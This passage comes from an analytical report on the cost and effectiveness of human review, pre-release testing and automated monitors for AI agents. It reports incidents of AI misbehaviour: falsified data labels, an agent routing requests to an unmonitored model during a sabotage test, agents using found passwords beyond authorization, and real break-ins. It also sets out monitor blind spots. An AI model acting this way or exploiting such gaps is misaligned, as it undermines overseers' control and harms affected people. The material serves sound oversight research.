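The second and last rows use rates from Anthropic's automated monitor. On the company's internal traffic, the monitor's fast first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first has flagged, reduced this to 0.4 per cent but also let more dangerous actions through. If people did the second stage's job, a company would need fewer than one reviewer per agent, even if each could do only 50 reviews. If people reviewed every action under the same limit, it would need ten reviewers per agent, and the agents would save labour only if each action took a very long time to do by hand.

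Filtering the queue may also help reviewers notice dangerous commands, because these make up a larger share of what they read and they have more reason to expect them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

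Airports manage a similar problem with rest breaks. European rules normally limit a screener to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. On that schedule, the reviewers in the example would read for only four of their six hours, and full review would take about 1,040 people instead of 694. Airport screening shows that people will pay to have every bag checked when they fear the consequences enough, but paying for it does not ensure that it works. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

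### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A rested reviewer also has to understand what the agent is doing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use of AI erodes the abilities needed to supervise it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails.

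A person approving an agent's actions has to track its plan, past steps and tools while doing their own work. Under that load, people look for quick signs that all is well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also train models on human feedback, so careless approvals may reinforce the mistakes in the next model.

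Much of their evidence comes from chatbots and essay writing rather than from agents. A closer measurement comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, but skilled people seem to have got worse at a task they had done for years.

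Hiring more people will not remove this limit, since the new reviewers will lose their skills too. Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses in the agent's work, rotation of reviewers, training to recognise fatigue, and procedures that preserve expertise. A company can afford all of these, but they also slow the work.

### Reviewing finished changes at Google

Google seems at first to be an exception. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reported that AI generated three-quarters of the company's new code, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating parts of the company's AI research but that "humans remain involved". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that humans still had to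 steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

Google counted code changes, each the finished product of many actions, and a developer can read a change without having watched the agent open each file. "Steer or contribute" is also broader than review, because a person who only told the agent what to do has steered it. The 88 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that people still direct most of the work, but not that they approve its steps.

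The Decoder reported that agents and developers working together finished a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier, which weakens the claim that human involvement defeats the purpose of agents. If each agent's 500 actions in the example company add up to four finished changes, and a person needs 15 minutes to read each change, the company needs 167 reviewers. Each reviewer would read 24 changes a day and have time to think about them.

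Reviewers who read only the finished change cannot stop an agent's harmful actions along the way. If the agent deletes a shared database while producing the change, they will find out too late or not at all. Reading one agent's work also will not reveal what several agents are doing to one another, just as no single broker could foresee the flash crash. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of such systems. When the agents belong to different organisations, no single organisation can stop them all.

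### Actions that can wait

Reviewing an AI agent's finished work is enough when somebody can still undo it. Otherwise, a person has to review an action before the agent takes it, and whether that is feasible depends on how much harm the delay does.

Many of the most dangerous actions can wait for a person to approve them, though approval costs money and requires some patience. Delaying a payment by an hour rarely does much harm, and companies already require a second signature on large payments. Deletions can also wait, or the system can hide the files immediately and destroy them a month later, which gives a person time to object.

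Anthropic similarly relies on reversibility. In auto mode, Claude Code edits files inside the user's project without even an automatic check, because version control keeps the old text and the user can review the edits later. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.

Per-action approval is infeasible for an AI agent on the telephone, however many reviewers the company hires. If a person had to approve each sentence, the caller would hear 30 seconds of silence every time and hang up. Radio stations broadcast live shows a few seconds late so that a producer can cut out an obscenity, but this works only because the listeners are not replying.

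A company can often delay the consequences of what an agent says, though. An agent may promise a refund during a call, and a person can still check the payment before the money leaves. A supervisor can also listen to a few calls and take over when one goes wrong. So the company can stop approving every sentence and still have a person approve the few actions that could do lasting harm. It has to decide in advance which actions those are, and Turan's three reviewers disagreed about which ones to include.

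### Twenty seconds for each target

Killing someone is irreversible, and there is some testimony about how long people spend reviewing targets chosen by an AI system. *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system, Lavender, that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the officers, the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, though the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

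The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and that such systems were only tools to help them.

If the officers' account is accurate, the number of names did not force them to review each one so quickly. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. At 20 minutes each, 69 people working six hours a day could have finished in a month, and at two hours each it would have taken about 410 people. A large army could find that many, although analysts who know the language and can judge the intelligence are scarcer than other staff. The officers also described pressure from above to produce more targets, which fits Legro's view that the organisation decides.

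Some decisions in war, such as whether to fire at a rocket crew that is about to launch, leave no time for a person to review them. There is more time to decide whether a named man belongs to an armed group, because an analyst can do most of that work before anyone knows where he is. Treating both decisions as urgent means skipping review of the second, even though there was time for it.

The American army has also been trying to make targeting decisions faster with fewer people. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the 18th Airborne Corps' use of the Maven Smart System. With it, about 20 people did targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to select or dismiss a target, though this was a goal and doesn't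 show how long anyone actually took. At that rate, 20 people sharing the work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision, while a staff of 2,000 could spend two hours of one person's time on each. The time available for judgment therefore depends heavily on how many people the army assigns to the work.

### What would settle the question

Much of the disagreement persists because nobody has varied the review conditions that more money could improve. Anthropic's experiment measured one kind of reviewer in one setting. A better experiment would plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in a real queue, much as airport scanners insert images of weapons into passengers' bags, and vary how long reviewers have, how many requests they read before a break, and how well they know the system. If experts with five minutes per request and a light load caught nearly everything, the limit would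 be budget, but if they still missed most of the dangerous actions, the results would show that people review single commands badly however much is spent.

The 25 per cent difference in output needs a fairer test too. Anthropic could randomly assign similar tasks to manual approval, automatic approval or review of the finished work, and count how many each group completes. Someone should also measure how long each kind of action can wait before it loses most of its value. The limit is strictly physical only where that time is shorter than a person's reaction time.

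At $50 an hour, a 30-second review of an agent's action costs about 42 cents. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of those, reviewing everything pays for itself only when the average dangerous action would do more than about $30,600 of damage. If reviewers caught 90 per cent, the figure would be about $4,600. A company that finds oversight too expensive may therefore first need to measure what share of dangerous actions its reviewers catch.

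*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track how far they have automated their own research and whether oversight keeps pace. It argues that tests of what models can do may not reflect how much companies automate in practice. Google's code review records could probably help to show whether oversight has kept pace there, since they might reveal whether developers spent less time reviewing each change as the share of code written by AI rose from 25 to 75 per cent.

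## Whether cost and release schedules squeeze out testing and monitoring

A person can read only so many requests a day, but no comparable limit prevents a company from testing a model for another month or screening every customer conversation. Testing and screening require money, computing power and time before a launch. They are burdensome but still feasible unless these demands are very high, so it matters how much each practice requires and whether companies have cut it back.

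### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and that the tests had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testing took six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but less than a week for some later models.

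Developers and testers have published some of the dates. miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of Claude, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The testers include METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that evaluate AI models; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks; and the British government's AI Security Institute. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model.

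| Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2½ months before release |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
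| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The testers in the table do different jobs, so it is safer to compare figures from one tester at a time, and many releases have no published figure. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose during 2025 from one week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for a programming model in November. The AI Security Institute's time with Anthropic's largest models fell from eight days to three working days. The published figures therefore fit the Financial Times report up to early 2025, but they show no steady decline after that.

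The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests. Of the releases since 2025 in the table, only GPT-5 came close. METR received it four weeks before launch.

When testing time is short, the tester may be unable to reach a conclusion. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. It had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and on two of them it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. It found some misbehaviour, including falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task. But it said such low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, because the time was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. The developer had completed the step of inviting an outside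 tester, but the test could not provide much of the evidence it was meant to produce.

Outside testing costs developers little money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. The main burden is delay. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later, so 20 business days of testing with a nearly final model would have taken about 40 per cent of that time. That is a heavy burden for a company racing its competitors, but OpenAI had accepted nearly the same burden a year earlier.

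### Where testing grew

Some testers have gained deeper access to models even when they did not gain more time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes tests for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, along with the raw reasoning that these models write while they work. METR (2026) later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, with access to its raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

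OpenAI also added a stage of testing before its staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely as a programming agent. The model had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. Besides Apollo, the company brought in the AI Security Institute, SecureBio, the security firm Irregular and four private firms that tried to bypass the safeguards.

Much of the growth is in automated testing. One part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Ten thousand such chips would finish that in 20 hours. A company can do far more automated testing in fewer days, so the length of the test period mostly reflects how much time people had to think. Some automated tests are still slow, though. When OpenAI's experts set Astra to break into a web browser, it needed 29 hours, and then 12 more to adapt the attack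 to the official release. A tester with three days could run many such attempts at once, but would have little time to use the results to design the next round.

Developers do sometimes change release dates. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra because of its hacking ability and then released it in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released that family to a small group of partners at the American government's request. These are better examples of developers holding back a technology than any in the table, but neither shows a developer moving a date because an outside tester asked for another week.

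More testing time also helps little if testers have the wrong version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that this configuration blocked all the verified severe attacks.

### What it costs to screen a conversation

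A safety classifier is a program that reads a conversation and estimates whether it is harmful. The obvious design has a second AI model read every conversation. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes work with Google's models, this could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first.

Anthropic used smaller models to screen requests and replies for content about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that this screening added 23.7 per cent to the computing cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimate is based on the cost of tokens (words or parts of words) in a random sample of real queries, and it assumes an efficient set-up. A year later, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* put the added cost of a new system at about 1 per cent.

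Most of the saving comes from reusing work the model has already done. For every token, a model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

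The probe screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a separate classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost of such an arrangement as

C = C₁ + f × C₂

C₁ is the cost of the probe, C₂ is the cost of the classifier, and f is the share of conversations that reach the classifier. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, f was about 5.5 per cent. Running the new classifier on every conversation would have cost roughly half as much as the previous system. Running it on only 5.5 per cent of them would cost a little under 3 per cent as much, so the formula roughly matches the 3.5 per cent that the 2026 paper reports.

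Anthropic's headline overhead figures have different bases. The 23.7 per cent is relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1 per cent is relative to Claude Opus 4, a larger model, which makes any monitor's overhead look smaller. Comparing the monitors directly suggests that most of the fall is real. For wrongful refusals, Anthropic compares 0.05 per cent now with 0.38 per cent in the first system, but the version just before the new design had already reached 0.073 per cent, so the new design's improvement is smaller than that comparison implies.

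A probe adds almost no delay because it can score each token while the model is writing. A separate classifier adds more because it reads the text after the model produces it, though in a two-stage system only suspicious conversations have to wait for it. OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving agents avoids this delay by running alongside the agent, but the agent can then complete a harmful action before the monitor stops it. The SEC rejected reports of completed trades as a safeguard for the same reason.

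*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a probe at the AI company Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by only 0.6 per cent, but it ran on an extra GPU, the type of chip that runs the model. If the model occupied eight GPUs, a ninth would add 12.5 per cent to the hardware, a cost that the 0.6 per cent figure leaves out. The probe was still cheaper than having a separate model read the text, and it caught more of the harmful passages (93.1 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent) when both were set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless records. In the Gemini paper, however, probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

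### The cost of a million requests

Anthropic's list price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A chat request of 1,000 tokens with a reply of 500 therefore cost 1.05 cents. An agent that rereads 50,000 tokens of earlier work at each step and writes 1,000 would cost 16.5 cents a step. If computing costs are proportional to prices, screening adds the following:

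| One million of | Price | Screening at 23.7% | Screening at 1% | A monitor as costly as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat requests | $10,500 | $2,490 | $105 | $10,500 |
| Agent steps | $165,000 | $39,100 | $1,650 | $165,000 |

The true costs are lower, since prices include profit and developers can store text that an agent rereads. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, the classifier would turn away 500 of the million chat requests. If each refusal lost the company $1 of business, it would lose $500, compared with the $105 it would spend on computing.

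The 1 per cent figure is for the narrow task of finding content about weapons. A monitor for misbehaving agents has to follow the agent's reasoning and actions and judge whether the user would have wanted those actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool-using work for customers comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure. The cost could fall anywhere between the last two columns.

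### How much the monitors cover

OpenAI has published the most specific figure on monitoring of internal use. IT Brief Australia reported that less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal programming agents was not monitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups. For Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to all internal work in which the model uses tools, including training and tests, and paused any work that did not comply until it did. The pause is a small example of holding a technology back until it can meet a safety rule.

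Monitoring all known traffic still leaves a gap, because an agent may create traffic that nobody knows about. In one test, OpenAI's researchers told Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's systems, and it sent requests to an unmonitored model while continuing its assigned work.

Monitoring of customers' use is less complete. OpenAI monitors Astra in ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, which lets customers' own programs use its models. It does not monitor Astra in Chat Completions, another interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. Some Responses API requests have no link to earlier ones. The monitor checks each of these separately but cannot assemble the whole task or pause it automatically, so it may miss a harmful plan whose individual steps look harmless.

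Under a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI promises not to keep a customer's data, so it cannot always explain in detail why the monitor stopped a conversation. OpenAI lists these exceptions by product but does not give their share of traffic, so outsiders cannot tell how common they are.

Companies also need to state which harm a coverage figure applies to. Anthropic's probe screened every exchange in its trial, but only for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Gemini paper covers prompts that ask for help with hacking. Either company could truthfully report complete coverage for one harm while another went unmonitored.

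Developers cannot monitor a model that a customer runs on its own machines. Alfano and colleagues built their probe into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, so that customers could do the monitoring themselves, though they could also switch the probe off.

### The move from human raters to AI feedback

Years ago, developers replaced much of the human judgment in one part of training. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. A second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then trained the main model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

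That December, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which dropped the human rankings for harmlessness. They gave a model two answers and a written principle, asked which answer fitted the principle better, and trained on its choices. People still ranked answers for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues wanted supervision that could grow with the models, principles that anyone could read, and an assistant that explained its objections instead of evading questions. They also wanted to change the model's goals without the cost and delay of collecting new human labels each time.

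Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summarising text. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to those of a baseline model 71 per cent of the time with AI feedback and 73 per cent with human feedback. Lee's team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

Researchers have since begun using AI feedback to train the safeguards themselves. Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples that a model generated from written rules, and Alfano and colleagues trained their probe entirely on labels from language models. People now do more of their work before and after training, writing the rules and attacking the finished system. They spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's latest classifiers.

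Human ranking has not returned as the main method, and it seems unlikely to while AI labels are so much cheaper. It is debatable whether this counts as losing a safety norm, because developers treated ranking mainly as a way to make models useful. One improvement is that outsiders can criticise the written principles. But if the judging model and the model in training share a blind spot, no person reads enough individual answers to notice it.

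### Whether the cost problem is temporary

On a hopeful reading, engineers are removing the constraint. The cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell more than twentyfold in a year, much as brokers cut the delay of pre-trade checks. OpenAI also extended its agent monitoring to customers while the cost was still significant.

On the other reading, rising use and falling prices bring the constraint back. Rising use is the less serious problem. If traffic grows twentyfold, the total bill for screening may return to its old level, but the company also has far more revenue to pay it. Price competition matters more because if a developer halves its price and its monitor costs the same, the monitor takes twice the share of revenue. Willison (2026) quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found that Astra cost less than half as much per task as Claude Fable 5 for the same score on the firm's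 programming index.

A probe largely avoids this problem because it reuses the model's own computation. A separate monitor doesn't, and may have to become more capable as the agents it monitors improve. The optimistic view is therefore convincing for narrow classifiers of dangerous content, but much less convincing for monitors that assess an agent's actions.

Testing time doesn't fit either reading very well. Automation saves some time, but outside experts still need days to understand a new model and design experiments for it. OpenAI gave METR three weeks with GPT-5 and Apollo three days with GPT-6 Astra. The technology didn't require that difference, so this case is closer to Legro's view that organisations decide.

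### What companies would have to disclose

For testing, companies would need to publish the date each outside tester received the version that went on sale, the hours spent on the test, and any experiments the tester skipped for lack of time. They should also disclose whether a test result ever changed a launch date. Without that last disclosure, a long test that nobody could act on would look better than a short one that stopped a release.

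For monitoring, the useful figures are the share of computing that each product uses for it, and the shares of agents' actions that a monitor checks beforehand, afterwards or never. The most informative comparison would be before and after a price cut. If monitoring's share of computing fell while coverage and detection held steady, engineers would be making monitoring more efficient. If coverage or detection fell too, competition would be the likelier explanation.

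Model developers could supply only part of this. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that rules that rely on disclosure by providers work poorly for agents, because responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the company that builds an agent on the model and the customer who uses the agent. They also doubt that occasional inspections are an adequate tool for regulators. The outside auditors that six American companies have agreed to hire could collect the same figures every quarter, but this would do little to settle the question if the auditors needed the company's approval to publish, as METR did with GPT-5.6.

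## Whether automated oversight protects as well as human oversight

An automated monitor can replace a human reviewer only if it protects people as well as the reviewer did, however little it costs to run. A good reviewer catches errors, decides unclear cases, answers for those decisions, and can stop the system. Monitors are now better than most people at catching obvious errors, and they can block an action faster than any person. They do worse when the user's intent is unclear, and nobody can hold a program responsible for its decisions.

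Most published error rates come from developers testing their own products. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring, warns that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### Catching errors

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, also tested the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic ran it on the same commands and it blocked 89 per cent of them, however long the session had lasted. The published totals give the full breakdown:

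| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed, so adding them to the monitor would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's. A second check by an inattentive person therefore adds even less than that person's own catch rate suggests.

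The monitor did worse on real cases. In March 2026 Anthropic tested it on 52 "overeager" actions from its own staff's sessions. In each, the agent had tried to finish a task by doing something the user would not have approved, such as using a password it had happened to find. The monitor let 17 per cent through. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. It may be higher still, because the sample contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, and so omits any that nobody noticed.

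Anthropic accepted more missed actions in exchange for fewer interruptions. The monitor's fast first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but raised the miss rate to 17 per cent.

Outside testing has improved the monitor since then. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor in response. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

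Another test was less informative about the monitor because almost no attacks succeeded even without it. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude agents with hostile text. None succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also compared harm in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Harm is a better measure of protection than the number of blocked commands, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

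### Half a million actions a day

A low miss rate can still leave many misses. Take again the company whose 1,000 agents perform 500,000 actions a day, and suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The number of dangerous actions that get through each day is

M = N × d × m

N is the number of actions, d is the share that are dangerous, and m is the share of dangerous actions that the review misses. Here N × d is 50.

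| Review | Miss rate | Misses a day | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers alone, planted commands | 86.4% | 43 | 15,800 |
| Monitor alone, planted commands | 11.0% | 5.5 | 2,000 |
| Both, planted commands | 10.4% | 5.2 | 1,900 |
| Monitor alone, real overeager actions | 17% | 8.5 | 3,100 |
| An imaginary, much better monitor | 1% | 0.5 | 180 |

Even the hypothetical monitor, which catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions, has a 97 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 350 that occur in a week (1 − 0.99³⁵⁰). Most misses would probably do little damage, but a company relying on a monitor to prevent a disaster has to consider the most damaging ones.

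The monitor also has a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent. It blocks about 2,000 harmless actions a day and about 42 dangerous ones, so 98 per cent of its alarms are false. Using only the stricter first stage would catch about five more dangerous actions a day but raise some 40,000 more false alarms.

The formula treats misses as independent, but a monitor tends to miss the same kind of problem repeatedly. Two human reviewers may overlook different problems, whereas companies that use the same monitor will all miss the same ones. Knight Capital's order router repeated one error for 45 minutes because no check was placed where it could catch the error.

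### Seven months to find an incident

A monitor's miss rate covers only the actions it examined. Claude models broke into real systems in four incidents during hacking tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, or records of a model's work, but overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access.

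The share of harmful actions that a company catches is roughly its coverage multiplied by the monitor's catch rate. A monitor that reads 80 per cent of the traffic and catches 89 per cent of the harmful actions in it catches about 71 per cent of all harmful actions.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Nobody could have done this by hand, because even at 30 seconds per transcript, which is far too little, one person would have needed about 2,700 working years. An investigation of an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, a library of AI models, similarly concluded that agents produce so much activity that people cannot realistically monitor them without more AI (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI models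 are becoming unknowable*).

Without an automated monitor, searches like this one realistically would not happen. But human staff at Anthropic set off the discovery of the fourth incident when they came across the missing transcripts while gathering material to share with METR.

### Unclear cases

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the shared history of the code. The request is related to that action but does not authorise it. Anthropic tried rewriting the monitor's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

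The user has an advantage here because they know what they meant, and a stranger hired to approve commands has much less of one. Users also reject an agent's plans far more often than its single commands, so they seem to exercise judgment when a question is worth their attention. But the monitor must identify a case as unclear before it can refer it to anyone, and it had wrongly classified these missed cases as clear.

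Anthropic has removed judgment from auto mode's handling of some actions. Auto mode is now meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user seems to have asked for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule resembles a pre-trade check. It will sometimes block what the user wanted, which is a reasonable tradeoff when the action cannot be undone.

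### Who answers for a mistake

After Claude misbehaved on government websites during tests and internal work, Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Somebody had to explain what happened and could lose a contract or a job over it. Nobody can punish an automated monitor or ask it to promise anything, though it can keep a far better record than a tired human reviewer, which helps investigators.

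A company can preserve this part of human oversight without anyone approving individual actions by making a named person responsible for the monitor's settings and error rates. The American stock market rule does much the same when it requires a broker's chief executive to certify the broker's controls. The named person would have to defend the choice between 6.6 and 17 per cent.

Outsiders also need enough information to ask difficult questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The three METR researchers worked solely from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Under these terms, a reviewer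 could find a weak argument but would be unlikely to discover that a set of transcripts was missing. METR expects different terms in future.

### Stopping an action and stopping a programme

Machines are best at blocking individual actions. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before they happen, and Claude Code ends the process if the monitor blocks too many in a session with no user present. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both blocking and asynchronous monitoring, which examines work afterwards. Asynchronous monitoring can support an investigation or prevent a repetition, but it cannot stop the original act.

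Oversight also requires someone who can stop a whole line of work. In July 2026, during a hacking test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened internet access, redesigned the tests and began monitoring them in real time. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September. An automated monitor might have interrupted the attack, but it took people with authority over the programme to decide that the tests themselves were unsafe and accept two months of lost work.

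### Why monitors read a model's reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. A long problem may need more steps than one pass allows, so the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, as a person uses scratch paper. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. A monitor can also read this text, which may reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it.

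*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, points out that such reading has helped researchers detect cheating during training and learn whether a model knew it was being tested. The paper argues that the text is useful as long as a reader can tell from it whether, for example, the model is about to cause harm, even if the text doesn't describe everything the model computes.

Auto mode's monitor is not given this text. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because Anthropic feared that the agent's explanations might mislead it. In tests, the monitor did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Anthropic considers monitoring actions and reading reasoning complementary. Monitoring actions can catch a harmful command whatever the model wrote beforehand, while reading its reasoning can expose a bad intention behind commands that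 look harmless.

Written reasoning is slow and expensive. At $15 per million tokens, 30,000 tokens of reasoning cost 45 cents, and the user has to wait for the model to write them all. A developer can save money by using a model that does more in each pass, or by rewarding short reasoning, which may turn into a private shorthand. A developer could also have the model pass numbers from one step to the next instead of words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while a list of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can carry 65,536, nearly 4,000 times as much. That extra capacity is attractive to engineers, but people can't read the numbers as they can read tokens.

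OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better text prediction and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Some kinds of training can also give a model more control over what it writes. These abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor can follow a model, but OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), drew on interviews with 25 experts and found disagreement about whether designs that reason without text will become dominant.

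OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models. According to Mills, OpenAI says this was unintentional and disputes The Information's account of a new technique that may have made the model less transparent. If OpenAI is right, the change is worrying in a different way, because a safeguard can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it, as in Rasmussen's model of drift.

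### What developers have promised

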